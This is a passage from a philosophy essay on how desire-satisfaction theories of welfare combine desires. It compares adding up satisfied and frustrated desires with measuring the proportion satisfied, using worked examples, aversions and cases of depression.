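# Adding up satisfied desires or measuring the proportion satisfied: two ways to score welfare

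## Why a desire theory of welfare needs a rule for combining desires

Welfare, or well-being, is how good a life is for the person living it, as distinct from how moral or admirable it is. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective-list theorists hold that several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, also called preferentism or the desire-fulfilment theory, welfare consists in getting what one desires.

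In the handbook survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2016) finds the idea in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles argues that to truly live, a person should let his desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Plato raised the view in order to reject it. Henry Sidgwick gave what may be the first thorough discussion much later, in *The Methods of Ethics*. The theory became influential in the twentieth century, especially among economists, who needed a notion of welfare they could measure. It is attractive mainly because it is hard to believe that anyone can benefit a woman by giving her things she has no interest in and never will.

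Defenders of the theory tend to say that a life goes well "to the extent that your desires are satisfied", as Heathwood (2006) puts it in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. Greaves and Lederman (2018) use nearly the same words in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*. The phrase "to the extent that" is ambiguous, because a person has many desires at once, some satisfied and some not, and they change from year to year. The extent could be the total amount of satisfied desire, the share of all her desires that are satisfied, or something else, and these measures can give very different results.

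### The inputs

Any rule for combining desires needs a list of the person's desires, the strength of each, and the degree to which each is satisfied.

A desire is satisfied when its object obtains and frustrated when it does not. On the standard view, this does not depend on feelings. If a woman wants her brother to recover from an illness, her desire is satisfied if he recovers, even if she never finds out. Some desire theorists think that she benefits only if she knows, or at least believes, that she has got what she wanted. Heathwood (2006) favours a version of this view, as does Forrester in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*. Such a requirement changes which satisfactions count, but the theory still needs a rule for combining them.

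Many desires can also be partly satisfied. Someone who wants to speak fluent Portuguese can be halfway to fluency. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) therefore lets satisfaction take any value from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), though he allows that one could use only 0 and 1.

The strength of a desire, written d, is its weight. According to Heathwood's survey, most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good and frustrating it does more harm. They agree less about whether it also matters how long she has held the desire. A person's stock of desire, D, is the total strength of all her desires, satisfied or not. Someone with one desire of strength 3 and two of strength 1 has a stock of 5. Aversions, meaning negative attitudes towards something, complicate this total a little, because some philosophers treat an aversion to noise as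 a desire for quiet and others treat it as a separate kind of attitude.

### A claim too weak to measure a life

Desire theorists agree that, all else being equal, it is better for a person to have a given desire satisfied than frustrated. Hemmerich calls this claim Better Satisfied than Frustrated and points out that many debates about the theory require nothing more. For example, when philosophers argue over whether a man who wants only to count blades of grass benefits from counting them, they are arguing over whether the claim holds for every desire or only for some. That may partly explain why, until recently, philosophers paid so little attention to how to combine desires.

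But Better Satisfied than Frustrated is a very weak claim. Suppose Mira takes up chess and comes to want to win her club's tournament. The claim ranks winning above losing, but it doesn't determine where never forming the desire ranks. The claim allows never forming it to be worse than both, as good as losing, in between, as good as winning, or better than both. At least three of these rankings are natural. If satisfied desires make a life good and frustrated ones merely fail to help, then never forming the desire is as good as having it and losing. If satisfying a desire only spares Mira the harm of a frustrated desire, then never forming it is as good as having it and winning. If winning helps and losing hurts, then never forming the desire falls in between. The same question arises if Mira already has the desire and then drops it.

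Such cases are common because people form and lose desires all the time, and Hemmerich adds that satisfying one desire often produces the next. A man who has long wanted a house buys one, and within a month he wants a new kitchen and a quieter street. Taken alone, the satisfied desire for a house counts in his favour. But whether he is better off overall depends on how the new desires affect his welfare, which the weak claim does not cover.

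*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) discusses an objection that relies on a stronger assumption than Better Satisfied than Frustrated. The objection is that desire theorists seem committed to saying that, as far as self-interest goes, a person should be neutral between satisfying a desire she already has and replacing it with an equally strong desire and satisfying that one. This looks wrong, and Yu replies that people in such situations realistically have further desires that the descriptions of the cases leave out. Whether or not this reply works, neutrality does not follow from Better Satisfied than Frustrated, because replacing a desire means losing one and gaining another. Neutrality also requires that a newly formed satisfied desire contribute exactly as much to welfare as an old one of equal strength, which is already part of a rule for combining desires.

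The weak claim also does not yield a welfare level. It ranks two versions of one life that differ in a single respect, and no number of such rankings establishes how well off the person is. Similarly, agreeing that a right answer is better than a wrong one does not settle whether an exam mark should be the number of right answers or the percentage. This choice can change who comes first only when candidates sit papers of different lengths. The choice between counting satisfied desires and measuring the proportion satisfied likewise matters when the list of desires changes, which is why the dispute has centred on such changes. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, Barrett (2021) tries to answer the objection that desire theorists have no plausible account of degrees of well-being, at least where people gain or lose desires.

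Hemmerich grants that a desire theorist could decline to choose a rule and defend only limited principles, for example that forming a new desire and having it satisfied makes a person better off, other things equal. But he thinks a central task for a theory of welfare is to explain what a person's level of welfare consists in. That seems right, if only because people often make judgements that presuppose such levels, such as who in a group is worst off.

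Another possible way to avoid combining desires is to consider only a person's desires about her life as a whole, but this works only partly at best. On this "global" version of the theory, which Heathwood's survey sets beside the summing version, the best life for someone is the one she most wants to lead. That seems to identify the best life without adding anything up, but a ranking of the lives Mira might lead doesn't show how much better one is than another, or how any of them compares with somebody else's life. Hemmerich also observes that a global theory is more plausibly a restriction on which desires count. Mira may have several desires about her whole life, satisfied to different degrees, and the theory would still need a rule for combining them.

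### Levels, changes over time, and gains

Ines has 10 desires, all satisfied. Omar has 60, of which 50 are satisfied and 10 frustrated. If every desire has strength 1, who is better off?

Better Satisfied than Frustrated implies that Omar would be better off if he got one of the ten things he lacks, all else being equal. It implies nothing about how he compares with Ines. If we add up satisfied desires, Omar scores higher, by 50 to 10. If we measure the proportion satisfied, Ines scores higher, because she has everything she wants and Omar has five sixths of what he wants, about 83%. Both are sensible readings of "to the extent that".

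The same problem arises when we compare one person's welfare at two times, even though only one mind is involved. Suppose that Omar's list is the one Ines will have in ten years, after she has moved abroad, married and taken up a demanding career. The numbers are the same as before, so the two ways of scoring welfare still give different answers about whether her life has improved.

The choice of rule also affects who would gain more from help. Suppose one of Ines's desires has just been frustrated, leaving her with 9 out of 10 satisfied, and a friend can either satisfy it or satisfy one more of Omar's desires. On a simple sum, either favour adds one unit. On a proportion, Ines would gain ten percentage points and Omar less than two, so helping Ines does six times as much good. Who is better off and who would benefit more are separate questions, and a decision about whom to help may depend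 on either. Both questions also arise for any other being that has desires, including AI agents with very many goals, if such agents have desires.

Comparing welfare between people also requires assuming that a strength of 1 means the same for Ines as for Omar. Desires suit such comparisons better than preferences do, because a desire has a strength of its own, without reference to an alternative. A preference is always for one thing over another, so nothing in Ines's and Omar's rankings of their options would put the two people on a common scale. Barrett has argued on similar grounds that anyone who bases welfare on people's attitudes should appeal to desires instead of preferences. Whether the strengths of different agents' desires are comparable is a harder question, but the example assumes that Ines's and Omar's are.

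### Which desires count, and how many there are

The numbers 10 and 60 also depend on decisions about what goes on the list.

Most desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. They leave out instrumental desires, which a person has only because she thinks their objects will lead to something else she wants. In Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), a man wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. If the machine comes on but no music plays, he is no better off. In a similar case from Heathwood's survey, a woman wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her skiing trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good.

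The restriction matters even more if we count satisfied desires. A man who wants to hear a concert may also want to buy a ticket, catch the 6.40 train and find his seat. If all of these desires counted, one concert would add four satisfied desires to his total, and people whose aims require many steps would look better off for that reason alone.

The restriction is open to doubt, however. Heathwood describes a father who wants to see top grades on his son's report card, and does. This seems good for the father, though his desire may be merely instrumental. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, also notes that some intuitions favour counting instrumental desires. In the example of Ines and Omar, all the desires are intrinsic, so this dispute does not affect the numbers.

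We must also decide when a person has to hold a desire for it to count. Suppose a man wants rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party for most of his life, but a week before the party his taste changes to easy listening. Heathwood's 2006 paper uses this case to argue that a desire should count only if the person still has it when he gets its object. Otherwise the theory would favour giving people things they no longer want. Heathwood's survey describes a case that points the other way, in which someone loses the wish to go skydiving before his fortieth birthday, does not go, and then regrets it for years. Perhaps it would have been in his interest to go. The simplest approach is to choose a period, such as a year, and count each desire a person holds during it as satisfied if what she wants is the case while she wants it.

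Any rule for combining desires must also determine what counts as one desire. Hemmerich merges desires by their objects, so several attitudes towards the same thing count as one desire with a single net strength. That deals with duplicates, but objects can themselves be divided in more than one way. Wanting a holiday in Rome and Florence, for example, could be one desire or two. Splitting one desire of strength 2 into two of strength 1 leaves the totals unchanged. If each part keeps the full strength of 2, however, the person's total strength of desire doubles merely because the description has changed. Desires can also be divided by time. Heathwood suggests in the 2005 paper that desires occur at instants or very brief intervals, so an hour spent wanting music and hearing it is a long series of satisfied desires. This causes no problem if each one counts in proportion to how long it lasts,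 but it does if someone treats them as thousands of separate desires held at once.

Omar's scores depend heavily on how his desires are counted. Suppose that 40 of his 50 satisfied desires turn out to be four desires, each described in ten ways, and that each of the four has a strength of 1. He then has 14 satisfied desires and 10 frustrated ones. His total drops from 50 to 14, not far above Ines's 10, and his proportion drops from 83% to 58%, though nothing in his life has changed.

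## Adding up satisfied and frustrated desires

The simplest way to score a life is to add up the strengths of its satisfied desires. Suppose a person has n desires. Each has a strength, d, and a degree of satisfaction, s, between 0 and 1. Her satisfied sum, S, is then

S = d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ

A fully frustrated desire has s = 0, so it adds nothing and takes nothing away. The net sum, N, does take something away. It subtracts the frustrated part of each desire, d(1 − s), from the satisfied part:

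N = (d₁s₁ + … + dₙsₙ) − (d₁(1 − s₁) + … + dₙ(1 − sₙ))

A satisfied desire of strength 3 adds 3 to both S and N. A frustrated desire of the same strength adds 0 to S and −3 to N. S is also known as totalism or the Absolute Model, and Hemmerich calls N differentialism.

Omar's satisfied sum is higher than Ines's on both counts of his desires. His N is 40 on the original count but 4 on the stricter one, which is below Ines's 10 on either rule.

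The total strength of a person's frustrated desires is her stock of desire minus her satisfied sum, D − S, so N = S − (D − S) = 2S − D. If the stock stays the same, any increase in S raises N by twice as much, so the two rules rank outcomes for her in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the stock of desire differs between outcomes. For example, if she forms a new desire of strength 1 and it is frustrated, D rises by 1 and S is unchanged, so N falls by 1.

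Partly satisfied desires make N look a little odd. Suppose someone wants, with strength 1, to speak fluent Portuguese and is 40% of the way there. Her progress adds 0.4 to S, but it adds 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to N, so on the net sum she would be better off if she had never wanted to learn. The desire counts in her favour only once she is more than halfway to fluency, and it is hard to see why halfway should matter. Hemmerich points out that N is S with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. He adds that one might find N most plausible if every desire is either satisfied or not, though he takes no side.

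### Who holds which view

Philosophers often write about the sum of desire satisfaction without specifying whether frustrated desires reduce it, which has caused some confusion about who holds which view. Van der Deijl and Brouwer (2021), whose objections to both adding and averaging started much of the recent debate, cite Heathwood as evidence that desire theorists hold the Absolute Model. They quote the last clause of his official theory, which says that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its satisfactions and frustrations. But the preceding clause in Heathwood's 2006 paper gives each frustration a negative value equal in size to the intensity of the desire. That makes his theory a version of the net sum, and Hemmerich reads both him and Derek Parfit this way.

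Heathwood's examples also depend on subtracting frustrated desires. He imagines a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and so takes a boring, arduous job. The man gets what he wants, which seems to make him well off. Heathwood replies that this one satisfied desire must be weighed against all the frustrations of his working day, since being bored involves wanting to be doing something else. S counts only satisfied desires, so it would ignore those frustrations and the man would come out slightly ahead.

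His version differs from N only in that it counts a desire as satisfied if the person believes its object obtains, and as frustrated if she believes it does not. If she has no opinion, the desire neither adds to nor subtracts from her welfare. On the standard net sum, a desire always does one or the other unless it is exactly half satisfied.

The evidence for S is weaker. Valerie Tiberius (2018), whose theory appeals to a person's values instead of her desires, says that well-being consists in "total value fulfillment". Van der Deijl and Brouwer take her to endorse the Absolute Model, but the phrase doesn't rule out subtracting the values a person fails to realize. The clearest defender of S is Barrett, who argues for it in his reply to their paper and calls it totalism.

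### Bill, Eve, Will and Steve

Van der Deijl and Brouwer test the sum on four people, all of whose desires have strength 1.

Bill is extremely rich and wants things that money can buy, such as sports cars, massages and dinners at luxurious restaurants. He forms new desires quickly, and over some period he has 50, all satisfied. Eve is calm and keeps to a routine. She cooks much the same food every day, sees her friends and wants little else. She has 10 desires, all satisfied. Will is like Bill but forms desires even faster and can't quite satisfy them all. He has 60, of which 51 are satisfied. Steve lives much as Eve does but wants to escape that life. Some of the changes he has made are working, so he has 11 satisfied desires, but another 20 are frustrated.

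| | Satisfied | Frustrated | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Eve | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Will | 51 | 9 | 51 | 42 |
| Steve | 11 | 20 | 11 | −9 |

One objection to S is that it implies that Bill is five times as well off as Eve. Van der Deijl and Brouwer think that Eve's life is really good and that people with few desires may live as well as people with many, or better. Even someone who thinks Bill is better off may not accept that he is five times as well off.

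Their other objection concerns Will and Steve. On S, Will is better off than Bill, and Steve is better off than Eve, because each has one more satisfied desire. The frustrated desires make no difference, whether there are 9 or 20. This seems wrong to Van der Deijl and Brouwer, who think unsatisfied desires are a burden and Will would gain by becoming like Bill. They trace this judgement to Epicurus, who advised people to give up the desire for luxurious food and be content with simple things. Their "Epicurean Intuition" is that having fewer unsatisfied desires can sometimes benefit a person directly.

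The word "directly" matters because giving up a hopeless desire can also have good indirect effects. Will might sleep better or have more money for the things he can get, and a defender of S can count all of that. The intuition is that losing the desire is good for him even apart from such effects. If Will lost his nine frustrated desires and nothing else changed, his S would stay at 51, but his N would rise from 42 to 51. So the Epicurean Intuition conflicts with S and fits N. N also ranks Bill above Will and Eve above Steve, as Van der Deijl and Brouwer think it should.

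However, subtracting frustrated desires leaves Bill's and Eve's scores at 50 and 10, because neither of them has any frustrated desires.

### Is a frustrated desire bad in itself?

The net sum requires that a frustrated desire make a life worse, not merely fail to make it better. The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts this. If I want something and don't get it, I miss an improvement in my welfare, but missing a good thing is different from suffering a bad one. Lacking pleasure, for example, is worse than having it but is not itself a harm in the way that pain is.

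Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, replies that Kagan should have compared having a frustrated desire with not having the desire at all, rather than with having it satisfied, which is of course better. Suppose it is cloudy. If you don't care whether it is sunny, your situation is neutral, since you neither get nor miss anything you want. If you want it to be sunny, your situation seems worse than neutral. If it is, something in it must be positively bad for you, and the frustrated desire is the obvious candidate.

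This is essentially the Epicurean Intuition applied to a single desire, and I find it hard to resist in this form.

Heathwood's example does not, however, establish how bad a frustrated desire is, so it does not support the net sum's assumption that frustrating a desire does exactly as much harm as satisfying it does good. If each frustrated desire instead subtracts some fraction k of its strength from welfare, then k = 0 gives S and k = 1 gives N. Will scores 51 − 9k, which is below Bill's 50 once k exceeds one ninth. Steve scores 11 − 20k, which is below Eve's 10 once k exceeds one twentieth. A small penalty is therefore enough to get both rankings right.

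A large penalty also has a drawback. With k = 1, Steve's score is −9, so he is worse off than someone with no desires, although eleven of his desires are satisfied and his life is otherwise much like Eve's. His score stays positive as long as k is below 0.55. Anyone who shares Van der Deijl and Brouwer's rankings but thinks that Steve's life is good on balance should therefore set the penalty between one ninth and 0.55, but can't use these cases to narrow the range further.

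### How aversions enter the sum

So far the sums have included only desires. *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires* (Barrett 2019) developed the approach that later authors use to add aversions. On Hemmerich's version, an aversion is an attitude with negative strength. Suppose Ines has an aversion of strength −2 to traffic noise. If she lives beside a motorway, her aversion is realized and contributes −2 to S. If she lives somewhere quiet, it contributes 0.

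Alternatively, we can treat her aversion as a desire for quiet with strength 2. It then contributes 0 to S beside the motorway and +2 somewhere quiet. Moving somewhere quiet raises her welfare by 2 units on either description, but her welfare is 2 units higher on the second description wherever she lives. So a defender of S has to decide whether aversions are a separate kind of attitude. A defender of N doesn't, because noise contributes −2 and quiet contributes +2 on both descriptions.

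Defenders of S have a strong reason to count aversions separately. If S counts only desires, it can never fall below zero, and the worst possible life is one in which nothing the person wants comes about. Someone in agony would be no worse off than someone who wants nothing and feels nothing. Kagan and Heathwood agree that a theory of welfare must allow for lives that are worse than neutral, and S allows for them only if realized aversions count against a person.

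There is also independent evidence that aversions are separate from desires. Heathwood asks us to imagine a simple creature that can taste what is in its mouth but can't think about anything that is not happening. It may be averse to a taste, but it can't want the taste to be absent, because it can't conceive of the absence. The argument works if desire and aversion mean feeling attracted to something or put off by it, which Heathwood thinks is the sense that matters for welfare. If desiring something just means being disposed to bring it about, then a creature disposed to spit the food out does desire that the taste stop, and the distinction disappears.

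Treating aversions as separate from desires is more awkward for N. N subtracts the strength of whatever is unrealized, and aversions have negative strength, so an unrealized aversion adds to the score. Hemmerich asks whether forming a strong aversion to eating blue apples would make him better off, given that he will never come across one. He suggests that defenders of N could deny that aversions are a separate attitude, or could count unrealized aversions as neutral. Denying that they are separate seems to help little, since a desire never to eat blue apples would be satisfied just as easily and add just as much. Counting unrealized aversions as neutral avoids the problem for aversions, but then N also depends on whether an attitude is an aversion or a desire.

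### Barrett's defence of totalism

Besides raising the objections about Eve and Will, Van der Deijl and Brouwer object to how totalism explains the harm of depression. Barrett replies that totalism avoids their objections and that subjectivists, who hold that things benefit people only through their attitudes, should accept it.

A totalist can accommodate the Epicurean Intuition better than Will's score of 51 suggests. People who want something badly are usually also averse to going without it. Suppose Will is averse, with strength 1, to lacking each of the nine things he can't get. He lacks all nine, so his S is 51 − 9 = 42, the same as his net sum. Two such aversions would be enough to put him below Bill. If every desire comes with an equally strong aversion to its not being satisfied, S gives the same result as N does for the desires alone. A totalist can then say that Will benefits when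 he stops minding what he lacks, and that this makes the Epicurean Intuition attractive.

The two explanations differ over cases in which someone wants a thing but does not mind going without it. Heathwood describes a passenger on the train from Edinburgh to St Andrews who overhears a rumour that the company will be giving out free beer. He would love one and hopes the rumour is true, but when it turns out to be false he isn't at all disappointed. On N, hearing the rumour and forming the desire has made him worse off, while on S it has not, because he has no aversion to being without beer. The totalist verdict seems at least as plausible, and probably more so.

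Heathwood, who gave the best-known formula for the net sum, now tentatively concludes that realized aversions, not frustrated desires, are bad for people. He therefore now mostly agrees with Barrett. On this view, wanting sun on a cloudy day is bad for you because you will almost certainly be averse to the clouds. Heathwood also considers counting both frustrated desires and realized aversions as bad, but worries that this would count one misfortune twice, since the two usually occur together. If we add up satisfied desires and subtract realized aversions, as his later view suggests, we get Hemmerich's formula for totalism.

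Barrett also suggests that totalism may be able to handle adaptive desires, which people have trimmed to fit bad circumstances. Consider a woman with 10 satisfied desires and 20 frustrated ones who stops wanting the 20 things she can't have. Her S stays at 10, so by that measure giving up has not made her better off. Her N rises from −10 to 10, which is half the increase she would have had from getting all 20 things. But S conflicts with the Epicurean Intuition for the same reason it does well here, which is that losing frustrated desires doesn't raise it. We may want to say that a monk who loses his frustrated desires has benefited, but be unwilling to say the same of a prisoner, even when their numbers are identical. Appealing to aversions distinguishes the two cases only if the monk used to mind what he lacked and the prisoner still does.

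None of this helps with Bill and Eve, who have no frustrated desires and, as described, no realized aversions. A totalist might object that "five times" requires a meaningful zero point. Van der Deijl and Brouwer answer that even without one, Bill would be much better off than Eve. The gap between them equals the benefit of satisfying 40 frustrated desires on S, or 20 on N, where satisfying each one adds 2 units.

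A more promising reply is that the example is hard to imagine as described. Eve's desire to see her friends is supposed to be as strong as Bill's desire for a massage, but most readers probably picture it as much stronger. If Eve's desires had an average strength of 5, her total would be 50, the same as Bill's. The counting problem matters too, because "seeing her friends" might cover a dozen desires. These points weaken the objection, but they do so by changing the strengths and numbers in the example. If those are as stated, both sums imply that Bill would lose four fifths of his welfare by gradually coming to live like Eve, even though he would be contented at every stage and never lack anything he still wanted. Anyone who adds up desires has to accept this, because the fiftieth satisfied desire adds as much to Bill's score as the first.

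## Dividing by all the desires an agent holds

Bill beats Eve on both sums because he wants more things. The proportion satisfied, P, removes that advantage by dividing the satisfied sum by the stock of desire:

P = S/D = (d₁s₁ + … + dₙsₙ) / (d₁ + … + dₙ)

P is 1 when a person has everything she wants and 0 when she has none of it. Bill and Eve both score 1, Will scores 0.85 and Steve 0.35. A frustrated desire adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so it lowers P even though nothing is subtracted. Because strengths appear in both the numerator and the denominator, doubling the strength of all a person's desires doesn't change her score. A defender of P therefore doesn't need to suppose that Eve wants her few things more intensely than Bill wants his many. This rule is known as proportionalism or the Relative Model.

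### Epicurus, James and Carlyle

The idea that people can do better by wanting less is much older than the formula. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and regards only some of the natural ones as necessary. He thinks natural desires are easy to satisfy and groundless ones hard, so someone used to plain food will rarely go without. He also thinks plain food gives as much pleasure as an expensive dinner once the pain of want has gone. This resembles P, on which Eve loses nothing by eating simply.

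But Epicurus was a hedonist. He used "pleasure" to mean freedom from bodily pain and mental trouble, and he advised people to limit their desires to attain it. He did not object to luxury itself, and thought that those who need it least enjoy it most. Unlike his view, P treats groundless desires like any others, and it falls when a desire is frustrated even if the frustration troubles nobody.

The psychologist William James came closer to the formula in 1890, when he defined self-esteem as success divided by pretensions. A person can raise this fraction by achieving more or claiming less, and James thought that giving up a pretension was "as blessed a relief" as gratifying it. He suggested that many Bostonians would be happier if they stopped presenting themselves as musical and admitted that symphonies bored them.

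If we read James's fraction as P, giving up a frustrated desire brings less relief than satisfying it, unless it is the person's only frustrated desire. Someone with 9 of 10 equally strong desires satisfied reaches 1 either by satisfying the tenth (10/10) or by giving it up (9/9). Someone with 5 of 10 satisfied gets to 0.6 by satisfying one more, but only to 5/9, about 0.56, by giving one up. In general, if a person's desires have total strength D, satisfying a frustrated desire of strength d adds d/D to P, and giving it up adds dP/(D − d).

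James was quoting Thomas Carlyle, who advised readers of *Sartor Resartus* to reduce their claim of wages to zero, reasoning that one divided by zero is infinity. Bacon (1993) argues in *Dividing By Zero* that Carlyle's algebra makes its point but also undercuts itself. The trick fails for P because Carlyle's numerator is independent of his denominator, whereas S counts the satisfied part of the desires that make up D, so both S and D go to zero when a person's desires disappear.

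### How P and the net sum are related

Since S = DP and N = 2S − D, the net sum is

N = D(2P − 1)

If the total number of desires is fixed, the number satisfied (N) rises whenever the proportion satisfied (P) rises, so the two rules rank outcomes alike. They can disagree only when the total differs between the outcomes or people compared, and even then they may agree. For instance, Ines scores higher than Omar on both rules if he has 14 of 24 desires satisfied, but only on P if he has 50 of 60 satisfied.

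The formula also shows that a larger stock of desires magnifies the net sum, whether that sum is positive or negative. If two people have stocks of 10 and 100 desires, and each has 80% satisfied, their net sums are 6 and 60. At 40% satisfied, the net sums are −2 and −20. So on N, wanting more things at the same P makes a life better if P is above ½ and worse if P is below ½. On P, the size of the stock makes no difference.

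### What one new desire does

Suppose a person forms a new desire of strength d and it is satisfied to degree s. The numerator grows by ds and the denominator by d, so P changes by

(S + ds)/(D + d) − S/D = d(s − P)/(D + d)

A fully satisfied desire therefore adds d(1 − P)/(D + d), and a fully frustrated one subtracts dP/(D + d).

Because P is an average, a new desire raises it if it is satisfied more than the person's existing desires are on average, and lowers it if it is satisfied less. For example, a desire to speak fluent Portuguese that is 40% satisfied raises P for someone at 0.3 and lowers it for someone at 0.8. On the net sum, the same desire would raise a person's score only if it were more than half satisfied, regardless of how satisfied their other desires are.

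The number of desires an agent holds matters here too, because a single desire changes an average over many desires less than an average over few. One new frustrated desire would lower Eve's score by about 0.09 and Bill's by about 0.02.

An agent's average can also fall when more of her desires are satisfied. Suppose Mira has 10 desires of strength 1, of which 9 are satisfied. In one possible future, she takes up chess, wants to win the club tournament and loses. In another, she moves to a new city and forms 10 new desires, of which 6 are satisfied.

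| | Satisfied | Stock | S | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira now | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Loses the tournament | 9 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Moves to the city | 15 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.75 |

Both sums rank the move first. P ranks it last, below a future in which Mira gains nothing except a disappointment. To leave her at 0.9, the move would have to satisfy nine of the ten new desires. A defender of P can say that after the move she lacks a quarter of what she wants, up from a tenth, and that this is a real loss. But P then implies that anyone whose life is going very well would do better to avoid new interests unless almost everything about them will go right, which is hard to believe as a claim about what is good for that person. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, has the same problem, because adding people whose lives are good but below average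 lowers a population's ranking.

### Wanting nothing and getting nothing

A person with no desires has S = 0 and D = 0. The sums give her a score of zero, but P is 0/0, which is undefined.

One could stipulate a value of P for someone with no desires, but the formula doesn't determine which. If someone's desires are all satisfied and she loses them one at a time, P stays at 1 until the last one goes, which suggests 1. If her desires are all frustrated, P stays at 0, which suggests 0. Setting it at ½ would at least match the net sum, since N is zero when P is ½. Every choice produces a jump somewhere. If wanting nothing scores 0, a person with ten satisfied desires can lose nine without changing her score, then drop from the best possible score to the worst by losing the tenth. If it scores 1, a wholly frustrated person goes from worst to best by giving up her last desire, although giving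 up all the others did nothing for her score. A defender could instead leave the score undefined and say that a being with no desires has no level of welfare. That is acceptable for a stone, and perhaps for a creature that has never wanted anything, but less so for a person who used to want things.

P also has trouble with people who do want things but get none of them. If one person has a single desire and another has a thousand, and all are frustrated, P is 0 for both, while N is −1 for the first and −1,000 for the second. A new frustrated desire lowers P by dP/(D + d), which is zero when P is zero. By P's measure, then, someone who has nothing she wants can't be made worse off by further frustration.

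If all a man cares about is his daughter's recovery and she dies, it makes some sense to say that, from his point of view, things could not have gone worse. But this seems right because his desire is so strong, and strength cancels out of P. Someone whose only desire is a faint wish for sunshine also scores 0 on a cloudy day. A person with one satisfied desire and 999 frustrated ones does better, with a P of 0.001. N puts her at −998, which seems much nearer the truth. The satisfied sum, like P, gives both the father and the person who wants sunshine zero, but its defenders can at least appeal to aversions.

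### What happens when aversions enter the fraction

Hemmerich also gives a version of the formula for P that includes aversions. A realized aversion subtracts its strength from the numerator, and every desire and aversion adds its full strength to the denominator. P then runs from −1 to 1, and a person who has only aversions, all of them realized, scores −1.

Hemmerich points out an odd consequence of this version. Suppose a man has one satisfied desire and three realized aversions, all of strength 1. His score is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. If he then forms a desire of strength 1 that is frustrated, the numerator is still −2 but the denominator is 5, so his score rises to −0.4. A thousand more frustrated desires would raise it almost to zero. The Epicurean Intuition, which P was meant to satisfy, therefore fails for exactly the people whose lives are going badly. A milder oddity affects people with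 positive scores. If Mira, at 9 of 10, forms an aversion to something that never happens, she drops to 9/11, just as if she had formed a frustrated desire.

The formula scores each satisfied desire as 1, each realized aversion as −1, and each frustrated desire as 0, then averages the scores. If the average is negative, adding a frustrated desire raises it.

The anomaly disappears if we treat each aversion as a desire that its object not obtain. The man then has one satisfied desire and three frustrated ones, so P is 1/4, and a new frustrated desire lowers it to 1/5. P can no longer be negative, and a frustrated desire can never raise it. But the insensitivity at the bottom of the scale remains. On Hemmerich's formula, a person with only realized aversions rises from −1 to −0.5 when she forms one equally strong frustrated desire. On the revised version she stays at 0, which is less absurd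 but still doesn't count the new frustration.

However, recasting an aversion to blue apples as a desire not to eat them adds a trivially satisfied desire, which raises the score of anyone below 1. It also assumes that an aversion is just a desire for the opposite. But Ayars argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* that attraction and aversion contribute to well-being in radically different ways, because activity driven by attraction adds to a good life in a way that activity driven by aversion does not. Someone who agrees could keep aversions separate and remove the anomaly by scoring frustrated desires at −1 too. The man's score would then fall from −0.5 to −0.6. But this requires treating a frustrated desire as equally bad as a realized aversion, which Heathwood now doubts.

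### Depression

The best-known objection to P concerns people who have stopped wanting things. The paper that introduced Bill and Eve also describes Mark, who is depressed and wants only to sit on the couch all day watching YouTube videos. He used to enjoy tennis and was good at it, but no longer cares about it. He has the few things he still wants, so his P is 1, and by this measure he is as well off as Eve and better off than Will. In Hemmerich's starker version, Anna has lost every desire and aversion except a desire to lie in bed all day, which is satisfied.

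Loss of interest is a standard symptom of depression, so the objection doesn't depend on a far-fetched case. Suppose Anna had 40 desires before she fell ill, 30 of them satisfied. Her illness raises P from 0.75 to 1, but lowers S from 30 to 1 and N from 20 to 1. The sums change in the right direction and put her far below her old level.

However, the net sum N also implies that depression can improve a life if most of the person's desires were frustrated before. If only 18 of Anna's 40 desires had been satisfied, N would have been 18 − 22 = −4, and losing every desire except a single satisfied one would have raised it to 1. S does not have this consequence. As Hemmerich notes, neither sum makes Anna's present level negative, yet many people would want to say that she is badly off, not just less well off than before.

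Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, considers an extreme case. He quotes the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who came to lie on their bunks, ignoring roll call and meals and accepting punishment without seeming to feel it. Tully takes these people to have lost all desire, a state he calls complete conative collapse. They were plainly in a terrible condition. Yet if welfare depends only on the satisfaction and frustration of present desires, nothing was going badly for them, and they could not have been harmed by beatings or helped by being freed.

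On P such a prisoner has no score, so his gain from a better life can't be measured. On both sums his score is zero, which at least allows for a gain. If he is freed, recovers and comes to have 30 of 40 desires satisfied, his net sum rises to 20. But both sums still treat his present state as neutral, like that of someone who has never wanted anything, and a blow he does not mind does not lower his score.

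### Have the desires really gone?

All these verdicts depend on the assumption that depression removes desires. If it leaves them in place but stops people from satisfying them, P gives the right answer. Suppose Anna still has her 40 desires but can't get out of bed, and only five are satisfied. P falls from 0.75 to about 0.13, and N falls from 20 to −30.

Mariqueo-Russell, in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues that much severe depression is like this. One piece of evidence is the testimony of a father who knew that his son's wedding would be emotional and that any strong emotion, good or bad, set him off. To prepare himself he underwent electroshock therapy, which he had always hated the idea of. On the day he couldn't get out of bed, and it broke his heart. It would be perverse to say that he did not want to be there. His illness had cut the link between wanting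 and doing. (Confusingly, Mariqueo-Russell's name for the opposing claim, that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength, is also "proportionalism".)

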